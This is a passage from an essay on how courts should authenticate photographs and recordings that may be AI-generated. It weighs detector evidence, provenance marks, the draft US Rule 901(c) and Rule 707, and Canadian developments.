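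Along with a positive result, an expert on the detector would therefore have to give the court the score, the threshold, the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs with the company's actual key and, if possible, the part of the picture that contains the signal. An expert on the camera should check for known faults, a revoked certificate and signs that the camera photographed a flat screen.

A forensic examiner should then look for the original file on the camera and memory card. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article appears in the committee's papers, writes that examining the source device is the method that has held up most consistently in his work. The town's own drainage records and a neighbour's pictures may settle the matter more cheaply.

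Providers that follow the EU Code must supply a signed detection result on request. This would prevent an argument about which file the town's lawyer tested. If the result covered only a compressed copy from a website, the shopkeeper could demand a new test on the original.

In a US court, the town would still have to show that the method is reliable if it offered the result as proof of AI use. In the EU, a qualified seal on the result would create a presumption that the named company had issued it. That presumption is useful, but who issued the result is seldom the main dispute.

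### Whether AI evidence needs its own rule

Supporters of a special rule argue that the existing standard is too low now that anyone can make a convincing fake. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed her own version of Rule 901(c), warned the committee that witnesses and metadata checks may not detect AI manipulation. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, summarises a paper's argument that the federal rules rest on the assumption that people can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they cannot.

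Two people from the industry supported that concern at the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, does not expect a future scientific method for detecting AI images, and that she said watermarks are improving but will probably never be completely reliable. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

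Opponents of changing the rules say courts are coping. Bellin thinks the existing rules let courts deter and detect forgeries, including AI forgeries. The committee concluded in May that an amendment on deepfakes was not yet warranted, because few courts had faced the problem. In the survey of judges, 55% of those with no experience of a deepfake challenge favoured changing the rules, compared with 5 of the 15 who had experience. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience changes judges' minds, and fakes that nobody challenged would not appear in the survey.

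Cost is a better objection to requiring every party to authenticate every recording to a high standard, because the rule would be unfair to people without good records. Parties with good archives, modern cameras and money for experts can document a file's history, while a tenant with an old phone may have only a forwarded copy. Brinsa similarly argues that whoever holds a file's history gains power over its credibility.

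Draft Rule 901(c) mostly avoids this, because the higher standard applies only after the challenger has produced real evidence. The rule would have made little difference in *Amyda*, where there was no such evidence, but it could have led to a more careful inquiry in *Burnley* if the defendant had produced some. The case for Rule 707 is weaker for provenance marks, because judges can already demand an expert when a detector's result matters, though the rule would make that demand harder to evade.

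The Canadian Judicial Council has published non-binding guidance that applies existing principles to deepfakes, while Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting specific rules on AI-generated evidence, and the text is expected in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

The American committee plans to keep its deepfake draft ready in case it is needed. This is sensible because rulemaking is slow, but the committee should first amend the list of warning signs to state that missing metadata or a missing Content Credential is not enough by itself to support a finding of fabrication. Otherwise a challenger could force an honest owner to pay for a hearing merely because a messaging app had removed that information from the file.
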